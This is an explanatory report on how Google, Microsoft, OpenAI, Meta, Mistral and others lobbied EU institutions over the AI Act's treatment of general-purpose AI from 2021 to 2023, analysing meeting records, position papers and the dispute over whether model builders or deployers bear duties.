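# Corporate lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023

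## What was the dispute about, and how do outsiders know who lobbied?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, then had to agree on a text. They reached a political deal in December 2023, and the law followed in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Between the proposal and the deal, technology companies lobbied all three institutions. Much of this lobbying concerned general-purpose AI, a subject missing from the Commission's draft. General-purpose AI has so many possible uses that its maker cannot list them in advance.

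The Commission's draft sorted AI by how people use it. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, describes four levels. The first covered banned uses, such as social scoring, which rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personal data. The second covered high-risk systems, an estimated 10 to 15% of all AI, including some used in education, hiring, policing, migration and critical infrastructure. These would need a "conformity assessment", a check against the law's requirements, before going on sale. Chatbots and deep fakes, on the third level, would have a duty of transparency. Spam filters and video games, on the fourth, would be subject only to voluntary codes of conduct.

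All of this depends on someone being able to identify what the drafts call a system's "intended purpose", and a general-purpose system doesn't obviously have one.

### The builder or the user?

The dispute was over whether the AI Act's duties should fall on the company that builds a language model or on the firm that applies it to a high-risk use. For example, a newspaper might use a model to summarise articles, which carries little risk. A software firm might build the same model into a tool that ranks job applicants and sell the tool to employers. Because hiring is on the high-risk list, the tool falls under the Act's strictest rules short of a ban.

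In the Act, a "provider" develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" (called a "user" in early drafts) uses it in its own work. In the example, the model's builder and the software firm are both providers, and the employer is the deployer. Companies and officials often used "deployers" loosely to mean everyone downstream of the builder.

Neither provider is well placed to do the whole job. The software firm knows that its tool will be used to judge applicants, but it did not choose the model's training data and may have no way to inspect them. If the model learned a prejudice from those data, the firm can do little more than test for it and work around it. The builder can address the problem at its source, but may never hear that anyone is using the model for hiring. If the builder had to meet the high-risk rules for every conceivable use, compliance would add costs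 to the newspaper's summaries too. The large model companies emphasized this last point. Their critics answered that the firms downstream are often small and would end up paying for faults they hadn't caused.

A law can also divide the work by giving the builder some duties and requiring information to be passed down the chain. Most drafts after 2021 included some version of this.

### What each text did, 2021 to 2023

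The Council's presidency, which chairs its meetings and drafts its compromises, passes to a new country every six months, so several governments helped draft the text.

- 21 April 2021, Commission proposal. It had no provisions on general-purpose AI. According to Council minutes that Schyns cites, the Commission saw no need even for a definition, "as only high-risk use is regulated".
- 29 November 2021, first Council text, under Slovenia. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) added an Article 52a, under which general-purpose AI has no intended purpose and selling it triggers none of the Act's requirements.
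- 13 May 2022, French presidency proposal. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) deleted Article 52a and put duties on the builder of any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose.
- 6 December 2022, Council position, under the Czech Republic. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, but only once a later implementing act had settled how, as the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) explains.
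- 14 June 2023, Parliament position. A new Article 28b put duties on providers of foundation models: models trained on broad data, on which others can build many applications.
- June to December 2023, trilogues. In these closed negotiations the Parliament, the Council and the Commission looked for a common text. By 1 December France, Germany and Italy were still withholding support from the Spanish presidency's approach to foundation models, Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported.
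- 9 December 2023, deal. After three days of talks the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) announced a provisional agreement, with transparency duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

Commentators read the Slovenian text in slightly different ways. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* read it as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) read it as excluding them unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. This exception matters because, under Article 52a, anyone who gave such a system a high-risk purpose legally became its provider. In the hiring example, the software firm would have had all the duties for high-risk systems and the model's builder none.

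France's proposal reversed this, with large exceptions. The builder would have had to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions for use, and accuracy and security. It would also have had to check its own compliance, keep the paperwork for ten years and help downstream firms meet their obligations. But it could have avoided these requirements by explicitly ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized firms would have been exempt. When national officials discussed the proposal on 17 May 2022, some governments welcomed it and others wanted general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation", according to the minutes in Schyns.

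The December 2022 position kept the French principle but postponed its effect until after a consultation and an impact assessment. The Council of the EU noted that an implementing act would let member states "keep the final say". Schyns estimated the delay at a year and a half or more, and called it kicking the can down the road.

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) disagreed along party lines. The Greens and the Left proposed to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The conservative ECR group proposed that general-purpose systems should not "by themselves only" come under the Act, a phrase already in the Council's Article 52a. Drafters also borrow from one another, so shared wording does not always come from lobbyists. In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work on the Act proposed a high-risk label for systems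 that produce complex text without human oversight. By June the Parliament had moved to milder rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that under Article 28b foundation models were not automatically high-risk, but their providers had to set out for the authorities the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Generative models such as ChatGPT also had to disclose that their output came from AI, guard against illegal content and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

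### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the public evidence on who lobbied, and how often, comes from Corporate Europe Observatory. The group takes a side in the argument, since it describes its work as exposing and challenging disproportionate corporate influence on EU policy. But it explains its counting method and has published its meeting data and many of the documents it obtained, so others can check much of what it reports.

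The documents came through freedom-of-information requests, which can be slow. On 25 May 2023, Vranken asked the Commission's digital department, on the group's behalf, for its correspondence and meeting records with outside interests on the Act since January (Vranken, 2023, *Meetings on the AI Act*). The department had 15 working days to reply. It extended the deadline to 7 July, missed it, and did not answer two reminders. Vranken appealed in September, and the Commission missed its extended deadline of 10 November too. A reply with 16 attachments came only after that, when at most four weeks of negotiations remained.

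Other documents came from requests to the Swedish authorities. Companies sent their position papers to many national governments, so one government's files can show what others also received. The requests produced Council minutes for the first report. For the second, they produced papers from Google and Microsoft and a 134-page table of suggested changes from Meta. The group also interviewed about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts for the first report, some of whom spoke anonymously.

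The meeting counts for the Parliament come from MEPs' own entries. Parltrack, a project that automatically gathers Parliament data, collected these for the group. The first collection, on 16 January 2023, contained 35,287 lobby meetings on all subjects. The group counted a meeting as concerning AI if its title or "related" field mentioned AI or a similar phrase in any language, or if the entry mentioned AIDA, the Parliament's committee on AI. It then used public information to sort the lobbyists by type. For the second report, it did the same with data from 12 October 2023 and separately counted meetings that senior Commission officials had held that year.

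| Who held the meetings | Meetings on AI | With companies and trade associations | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, to 16 January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (56%) | 130 (13%) |
| MEPs, 2023 to 12 October | 277 | 185 (67%) | about one in ten |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 (end date not stated) | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |

Of the 565 business meetings in the first row, 391 were with companies and 174 with trade associations. Google had the most meetings of any organisation, with 28. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was second with 18, and Microsoft had 14. The digital-rights network EDRi had 11 and Meta had 10. Civil society groups had fewer meetings than business but still had access to the Parliament, and their representatives told Schyns that they found it more willing to listen than the Council.

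MEPs from the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61% of the industry meetings and 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left held 13% of the industry meetings and nearly half of those with civil society. This pattern could arise because lobbyists persuaded the MEPs they met, or because lobbyists on both sides chose to meet MEPs who already agreed with them.

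Lobbyists evidently shifted their attention from the Parliament to the Commission as the law progressed. Of the 277 meetings in 2023, 225 took place before the Parliament's vote in June. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings, when the proposal to label systems like ChatGPT high-risk was under discussion. Meetings with the Commission peaked in June and July, after the Parliament had settled its position. Google had ten meetings that year with commissioners and their personal staff, while all civil-society organisations combined had twelve.

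### How far the numbers can be trusted

The Commission figure later changed. In November 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory put the business share at 86% (84 out of 97, rounded down), and its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) repeated that figure in December. By March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gave 78% for 2023, without providing a count or explaining the change. The most likely explanation is that the new figure covers the whole year. If so, business had a much smaller share of the meetings added late in the year. If there were 30 of them, for example, only about half could have been with business. A change in how the group classified lobbyists would also lower the share. Either way, 78% is the better figure for 2023 as a whole, because the 86% figure was published before the year ended.

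Corporate Europe Observatory's press releases are less precise than its reports. Its November 2023 release described meetings "on AI" as meetings "on the AI Act", a narrower category. A keyword search also picks up meetings about AI in general, and because the first count goes back to 2019, it includes some meetings held before the Act was proposed. The second count dropped the AIDA criterion, so the 56% and 67% figures are not fully comparable.

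Missing entries are a bigger problem. Only the MEPs in charge of a file, the rapporteurs and the "shadow" rapporteurs who follow it for the other political groups, had to report their meetings, and some of them did so only after the group contacted them. No member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported any meetings on AI, which Schyns reasonably finds hard to believe. MEPs' assistants had no duty to report, yet one assistant said that successful lobbyists prefer to meet them because assistants do the drafting. The Commission's records were also incomplete, because until December 2024 only commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of departments had to publish meetings. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* concedes that the organisation's earlier analyses "could only cover the tip of the iceberg". Vranken's request was aimed at officials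 below the heads of departments.

Spending figures are even less specific, because they cover lobbying on all EU digital policy. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the tech sector's lobbying budgets rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, mostly because of the largest firms. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that they had reached €151 million by 2025. The AI Act was already law by then, so it cannot explain the whole increase.

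Even a complete register would show only that meetings took place, not whether they changed anyone's mind. Businesses also did not form a single side in the builder-or-user dispute. Siemens had 12 meetings with MEPs and Bosch had 9, and a manufacturer that puts other companies' models into its products may well want the builder to carry more of the duties. The European Digital SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology firms, advised its members against signing an industry letter that opposed rules on general-purpose AI because it saw no benefit for them. A count of business meetings puts such an association in the same category as Google.

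The Council's lobbying records are the thinnest. Its diplomats did not have to declare meetings with lobbyists, and many member states had no register of their ministries' meetings with them. An EU official told Schyns that such contacts were "a 100% responsibility of each member state". So when France, Germany and Italy held up the negotiations in November 2023, no EU rule required their diplomats to disclose whom they had met.

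## What did Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI ask for?

The companies' letters and position papers show what they wanted, sometimes down to the wording of a single clause, which meeting records rarely show. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made much the same requests. They wanted general-purpose AI kept off the high-risk list and the legal duties placed on whoever put a model to a high-risk use. By autumn 2023, Google and Microsoft no longer agreed about the most powerful models.

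### Google and Microsoft in 2022

In April 2022 Google's vice-president Marian Croak told a Politico conference, which Google sponsored, that "the balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers" needed to be defined more clearly. A month later France proposed its duties for builders of general-purpose AI (GPAI), and Google complained to the Commission that the proposal "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". In a paper it sent the Commission on 11 July 2022, which Schyns obtained, Google wrote that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk", and that their builders would find the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

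Human oversight is the clearest example. Someone has to be able to overrule a high-risk system. That person is a recruiter when the system is used in hiring and an engineer when it is used in a power plant. The developer of a language model can't design for either without knowing how the model will be used.

In an open letter to the Czech presidency in autumn 2022, Microsoft argued that the Act did not need separate rules on general-purpose AI. It wrote that a developer that did not know what its tool would be used for could not meet "any of the requirements" for high-risk systems. Five days after the Commission published its proposal, Microsoft had also sent an email asking how the Act would affect Europe's ability to compete with China, "where AI is less regulated and where investments are spiralling".

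Schyns answered that few small companies will ever build their own models, so exempting the firms that build models would leave "a massive hole in the regulation" and give people who suffered discrimination little recourse.

### What can a builder check without knowing the use?

In the case of the hiring tool, the work divides roughly like this:

| Subject | What the model's builder can check in advance | What depends on the use |
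|---|---|---|
| Data | Where the training data came from, and errors and prejudices in them | Whether the data resemble the applicants whom the tool will judge |
| Accuracy | Scores on general tests, and how often the model invents facts | How many good applicants the tool wrongly rejects, and how many are too many |
| Security | Resistance to known attacks | Weak points in the software around the model |
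| Human oversight | Known limits that a user should hear about | Whether recruiters have the time and authority to overrule the tool |

Microsoft was therefore wrong to say "any". But the companies were right that no builder could certify a hiring tool alone, because the last column contains too many items for that. France had partly allowed for this by leaving human oversight off its list of builders' duties.

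Google later supplied evidence against its own position on data. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) compares two imaginary models trained with equal computing power. One developer checks the data for bias, accuracy and completeness, and keeps testing the model for safety. The other does much less, and Google concludes that the second model would be less safe. Google was making a point about computing power, but the example does not depend on how the models are used. A developer can evidently do a good part of the data governance that Google had called difficult or impossible.

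How much a builder knows about later use also depends on how it distributes the model. In 2022 OpenAI offered GPT-3, its language model, through an online interface, and told EU officials that this let it review sign-ups and stop repeated abuse. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't monitor use this way. Companies therefore have a much stronger case for saying they don't know how a model is used when it is downloadable than when it stays on their own servers.

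All this favours dividing the duties rather than exempting the builder. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* called for checks and information-sharing along the entire chain, "starting at the top", and objected to letting builders avoid their duties with "a boilerplate legal disclaimer" against high-risk use. But a division can also put too much on builders. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, warned in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that imposing every duty in full on every foundation-model provider might strengthen the leading firms.

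### Trade associations and the US government

Trade associations made the same requests, including BSA, a software association that Microsoft created in 1988. BSA and nine other associations published a joint statement on 27 September 2022. According to BSA (2022), covering general-purpose AI would place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI", hurt open-source development and undermine innovation in Europe. Brakel and Uuk (2023) rejected the usual argument that regulation harms innovation. In *FLI Position Paper*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, they said they thought the success of European AI would depend on investment in computing power, data and talent, not on regulation.

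Small firms were divided over this letter. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign it. Its head, Sebastiano Toffaletti, told Schyns that large technology companies had approached some members for signatures. Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Allied for Startups replied that sponsors have no vote, that "all our positions are formed in consultation with our startup association members", and that the rules would also cover many European start-ups.

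Sponsorship doesn't prove that the sponsors dictated the position, and a start-up building its own model did have something to lose. But France's proposal had exempted small and medium-sized firms, so fewer start-ups were probably at risk than the reply implies.

The US government also made requests in a non-paper, an unofficial position document. Schyns dates it to September 2022, and Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) dates it to 24 October. October is more likely, because "September" in the title refers to the Czech drafts under discussion. The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) argued that builders "may have limited visibility on the subsequent use" of their systems, and that making them all follow the risk-management rules would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and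 in some cases impossible". The US government asked the EU to separate the builder's responsibilities from those of firms that turn a model into a high-risk system.

It also wanted the EU to remove two provisions if they obliged builders to share trade secrets with other providers. These two requests are in tension, because a firm that takes over responsibility for a hiring tool needs to know more about the model inside it, and the builder may consider some of that information secret.

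Schyns noted that the American requests closely matched the industry's. They were similar on general-purpose AI, but most of the US non-paper dealt with other matters, such as police cooperation and technical standards. The US government also already preferred voluntary frameworks, so the similarity alone doesn't show that companies wrote the non-paper.

### OpenAI's White Paper

OpenAI came to Brussels later than the others. Three of its employees first met Commission officials there in June 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) obtained the Commission's record of the meeting for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, an investigation for TIME. According to the record, the visitors were worried that "more systems, by default, would be categorized as high-risk". A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation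 should look like".

OpenAI did so that September, in a seven-page White Paper for the Commission and the Council. Perrigo published the whole document with his article on 20 June 2023. OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though it "possesses capabilities that can potentially be employed in high risk use cases". It asked for several specific changes, some of which were more moderate than the article's headline suggests.

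The most important change OpenAI sought was to the exemption in France's proposal. A builder could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI thought this would discourage companies from studying how people might misuse their models, because those that did would find such reasons and lose the exemption. It suggested exempting builders that rule out high-risk uses, periodically assess the possibility of misuse, and take reasonable measures against it.

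OpenAI's objection was a good one, but its proposed replacement was generous to companies that build AI models. A company could have known that customers were using its model to reject job applicants and still have stayed exempt, provided its countermeasures were "reasonable". Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now summed up the White Paper as "trust us to self-regulate". In his view, OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to let them become "a regulatory floor". He was only partly right, because OpenAI did offer to write misuse checks into the law, though as a condition for exemption from the main duties rather than a minimum for every company.

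OpenAI also opposed an amendment in the Parliament's draft report of April 2022. The amendment would have labelled a system high-risk if it produced text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or convincing fake recordings of real people. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E could do something like this, so OpenAI feared they would be "inherently high-risk" however people used them. It preferred to rely on Article 52, the Act's transparency rule, which requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI or with artificial content.

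The Parliament's June 2023 text did not contain the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the White Paper for Perrigo. She thought OpenAI, like other large companies, had used AI's public benefits "to mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation". OpenAI did have a financial interest, but its criticism of the amendment was fair, because a program that summarises newspaper articles also produces text that looks human-written.

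A third request concerned updates to high-risk systems. The Commission's draft required a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". OpenAI wanted to exclude changes that improve safety, such as teaching a system to recognise new forms of hate speech, as long as nobody could reasonably expect them to cause harm. If harm did appear, the provider would have to undo the change and complete an assessment before reintroducing it, a safeguard that Perrigo's report left out. The provider would still be the first to judge whether a change was likely to cause harm. A stricter hate-speech filter, for example, could block harmless posts by the people it was supposed to protect, and the provider might find out only from their complaints.

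OpenAI agreed that a system should count as high-risk if it makes hiring decisions or if employers rely on it "as a primary input" for them, and said it would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job. But the draft list of high-risk uses mentioned "advertising vacancies" and "assessing students", and OpenAI feared this would cover software that drafts job descriptions or exam questions for a person to edit.

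Those examples are reasonable, but OpenAI's proposed wording was looser than its explanation. The wording covered systems "intended to make decisions" about applicants' suitability, including by screening applications, but left out the idea of a primary input. The seller of a ranking tool could therefore have argued that the manager makes the decision and the tool only advises.

### Did OpenAI contradict itself?

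Perrigo contrasted the White Paper with the public statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 16 May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". He suggested licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities", according to ABI's *OpenAI CEO calls on Government to Regulate AI*.

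Eight days later, in London, Altman said of the EU's high-risk rules, which might have covered ChatGPT and GPT-4, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," according to TIME. He added that the law was "not inherently flawed" but that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He also told Reuters that the draft "would be overregulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back". Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that Altman wrote on 26 May that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". He withdrew his conditional warning within two days, but such warnings still put pressure on legislators.

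OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the White Paper at policymakers' request and that the paper addressed an earlier draft of the Act. It said that since then the Act had "evolved substantially" and the company had spoken publicly about the technology's growing capabilities. A spokesperson added that OpenAI supported the separate category for foundation models.

Altman's call for licences for the most capable models was technically compatible with the White Paper, which opposed labelling every general-purpose system high-risk, including GPT-3, an old model by May 2023. His London remark is harder to reconcile with his Senate testimony, because GPT-4 was among the most capable models in the world. If the proposed licensing threshold lay above GPT-4, he was asking for rules on future products only. If it lay below, he was willing to accept a licence in America while objecting to safety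 requirements in Europe. The two regimes would have differed in content, so he may have had good reasons for preferring one. But the White Paper did not propose licences, so anyone who heard only the public speeches would have been misled about what OpenAI was asking the EU to do.

### The trilogue papers of autumn 2023

By then, Microsoft had moved in a similar direction. In March 2023 it was still telling the Commission to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". In May its president, Brad Smith, called for licences for highly capable models, as Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reports. In September, in papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft welcomed the Parliament's "more targeted approach" to foundation models. It thought the Council's version would label many low-risk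 systems as high-risk.

In October the Spanish presidency proposed tiered rules for foundation models. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would have some transparency duties and "very capable" ones would have more. A further tier would cover "general purpose AI systems at scale", meaning widely used ones. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft asked for rules on "only the most capable category" of models, in effect exempting the rest.

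The tiers became public only on 17 October, and Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside information. That is plausible, particularly as Microsoft called the paper an "updated position". But the paper's main idea was more than four months old, since Smith had already singled out the most capable models in May. The request was also not simply an attempt to escape regulation, because the research group The Future Society expected both Microsoft and its partner OpenAI to be among the roughly ten companies in the top tier.

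In practice, Google resisted most binding duties on advanced AI models. It preferred to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications and to leave advanced models to a code of practice drawn up with industry. If the EU insisted on an extra tier of rules for advanced models, Google wanted performance tests to decide which models belonged in it and voluntary codes to set the details. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Google called for negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, but the tier Google explicitly asked them to reject was the one for systems "at scale".

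Google argued against thresholds based on the number of calculations used in training or on a model's number of users, both of which legislators were considering. It said that better training methods let developers get the same performance from fewer calculations, and that small models such as Mistral 7B had done surprisingly well. Google also argued that user numbers were no better a guide, because a few users in critical jobs can do more harm than millions with trivial tasks. It used the analogy of a crash test, which measures how a car performs and ignores how it was made.

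The weakness of this approach was that nobody had agreed on the tests. Google itself described benchmarks for advanced models as "very nascent". A developer can count training calculations before release, even if they track danger only roughly. A law that depended on unwritten tests would have had no effect until someone wrote them. Google also conceded that the Act should remain open to "certain non use-specific risks". This departed notably from its 2022 argument, because it means that a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

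Voluntary codes are also limited because companies can decline them. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports. The Act's binding rules still applied to Meta.

On several specific duties the companies were closer together:

- **Copyright.** The Parliament wanted summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. Microsoft called this "disproportionate and burdensome", Google "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta argued that the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". All three, Corporate Europe Observatory points out, were facing copyright lawsuits.
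- **Outside experts.** Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts. Google supported "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but opposed making outside testing compulsory for all. It cited a shortage of qualified people and the danger of leaking secrets or weaknesses. The US government, in a second non-paper in August 2023, suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.
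- **The environment.** Microsoft preferred to report on "energy efficiency" instead of "environmental impact", a narrower subject that would leave out water use, for example. Google and Meta also objected to the reporting duty.
- **Labelling.** Microsoft wanted transparency rules to cover only "image, audio and video", and Google only "deep fakes". Either change would have exempted chatbots' text. A year earlier OpenAI had offered those same transparency rules as the reason why its text generator did not need a high-risk label.

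Google's concern about outside testing is partly justified, since publishing a newly found weakness can help attackers. But a regulator can receive results in confidence, and Google wanted to disclose only its testing methods and procedures. The regulator would then know that a company had looked for problems but not whether it had found any.

Meta's contribution was the longest. Trilogue negotiators work from a table with one column for each institution's text and a fourth for the draft agreement. Meta sent governments a 134-page version with the fourth column labelled "Meta's suggestion", giving reasons for rewording dozens of articles and sub-articles. Corporate Europe Observatory observed that rights groups could hardly match this level of detail. An official short of time could copy a clause from the table, which gave Meta an advantage over groups that could only send a letter of objection.

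## Why did France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for foundation models?

On 30 June 2023, sixteen days after the Parliament adopted its rules for foundation models, more than 150 executives, investors and others published an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* opposing them. The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*). They objected that the Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases", and expected "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" for companies that build or use the models. They warned that innovative firms might then leave Europe, investors might withdraw, and Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity.

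The signatories gave no estimate of these costs. They agreed that the EU should enforce a duty of care in model development, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before the release of new models. Some later opponents of the rules did not repeat these concessions. But the signatories wanted the law to state only broad principles, with a body of experts filling in the details as the risks became clearer. So they objected more to the form of the rules than to placing duties on model builders.

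Many of the signatories ran companies, such as Carrefour and Danone, that were more likely to buy models than to build them. Lighter duties for builders could have left these companies with more of the work of complying with the Act, a problem the signatories did not discuss.

Corporate Europe Observatory names three initiators of the letter: Airbus's chairman René Obermann, the venture investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, and France's former digital minister Cédric O. The three researchers who founded Mistral, a Paris AI company then two months old, also signed.

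### Mistral's case

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the law to regulate applications rather than models. At a conference in October 2023, he compared Mistral's models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as useful software. He said responsibility for safety "lies with the application maker", though he thought companies like Mistral should give developers the tools to restrict a model's answers.

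Mistral had just released its first model, Mistral 7B, without any moderation. The model would explain in detail how to make a bomb, which the main competing models refused to do, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). "It was not a mistake," Mensch said. He thought the safest method was to build a model that could answer anything and then tell it what not to answer.

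Mensch's argument works if a software firm offers the model to the public through an application. The firm can add the instructions, and it knows its customers better than Mistral does. But anyone could download Mistral 7B and run it without such a firm, and then nobody would have had the responsibility Mensch described.

In a November statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2023), Mensch wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He added that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". The engine is a poor comparison because the EU does regulate engines. For example, it limits exhaust emissions from the engines of construction machinery, whatever the machinery is used to build. The comparison with a programming language is better, but Mistral 7B evidently contained instructions for making a bomb, which a programming language does not.

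Mistral's other argument was that regulation puts new companies at a disadvantage. In October O said of the AI Act that "it could kill Mistral, it could allow Mistral to grow", depending on the final text, VentureBeat reported. Mensch explained the reasoning in May 2026, testifying under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. He said regulation adds a cost that only solid companies can bear, so it favours large firms even when legislators mean to help small ones. Mistral by then had about 1,000 employees, five of them working on compliance, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Mensch called this manageable for Mistral but frightening for someone starting a company.

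The arithmetic partly supports him. Five people are 0.5% of a staff of 1,000, but they would have been more than a fifth of the 22 people who worked at Mistral in late 2023. Those five also deal with data protection and copyright, so the AI Act is only part of their work. Mistral was also unusually well funded for a start-up, having raised €105 million four weeks after its launch. Five compliance officers at €100,000 each would have cost it about half a million euros a year. Delays or liability could have cost much more, but the salaries alone would not have put it out of business. *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Mensch called the EU's regulation premature and too focused on technology but "in a workable state".

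### Aleph Alpha and the German government

Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, was not listed as a signatory of the open letter, but it made the same argument in Berlin. In papers that the German watchdog LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate only the application of AI models. Between June and November 2023 it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at a cabinet retreat at Meseberg.

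Aleph Alpha gained this access without a large lobbying budget. Its entry in the German lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists spending of €30,001 to €40,000 for 2023 and the equivalent of 0.35 full-time lobbyists. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the company did have powerful backers, including SAP and Bosch. As both a manufacturer and a backer of a model company, Bosch had interests on both sides of the dispute between model builders and users.

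The German government also had its own reasons to seek out Aleph Alpha. In April 2023, an internal memo at Habeck's ministry, the BMWK, recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press. There were few German AI companies for a minister to appear with. The 12 meetings gave Aleph Alpha plenty of opportunities to make its case, but ministers may also have discussed investment or public contracts with it, so the number of meetings doesn't show how much time went to the AI Act.

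### Cédric O's change of job

O advised French President Emmanuel Macron on the digital economy from 2017, then was secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). The open letter's list of signatories gives only his former government post, while Mistral's other founders appear under the company's name. A reader of the list would not have learned that O had a financial interest in the company.

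Mistral had remarkable access to officials for such a young company. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after it was founded. Social Europe reported that Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office over the summer, with O in charge of EU relations. Representatives of Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also dined with Macron at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time he could "say something one week" and see the head of state announce something based on it the next. His remark is the most direct evidence that start-ups influenced Macron, though he did not say that the announcement concerned the AI Act.

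O and Mensch also sat on an advisory committee on generative AI that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had set up, alongside Google, Meta and several French companies. PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) reported that Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly criticised O's role in December 2023. France's ethics authority, the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies (Digital Watch, *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*).

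If the ban on shares was as broad as these accounts suggest, O's stake in Mistral seems to conflict with it, unless the authority allowed an exception. The separate ban on lobbying would not have covered contact with a Commission official in Brussels, and a seat on a government committee let O give advice without asking for a meeting.

Critics also accused O of changing his mind. In 2022, while still in office, he told a conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation," and said he would accept different frameworks in Europe and America to get it. In May 2026 Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur of the French inquiry, suggested that his position had shifted when he joined Mistral. O, also under oath, replied that his views had not changed at all. He said that the provisions he had publicly opposed entered the negotiations only in September 2023, and that ChatGPT did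 not exist before November 2022.

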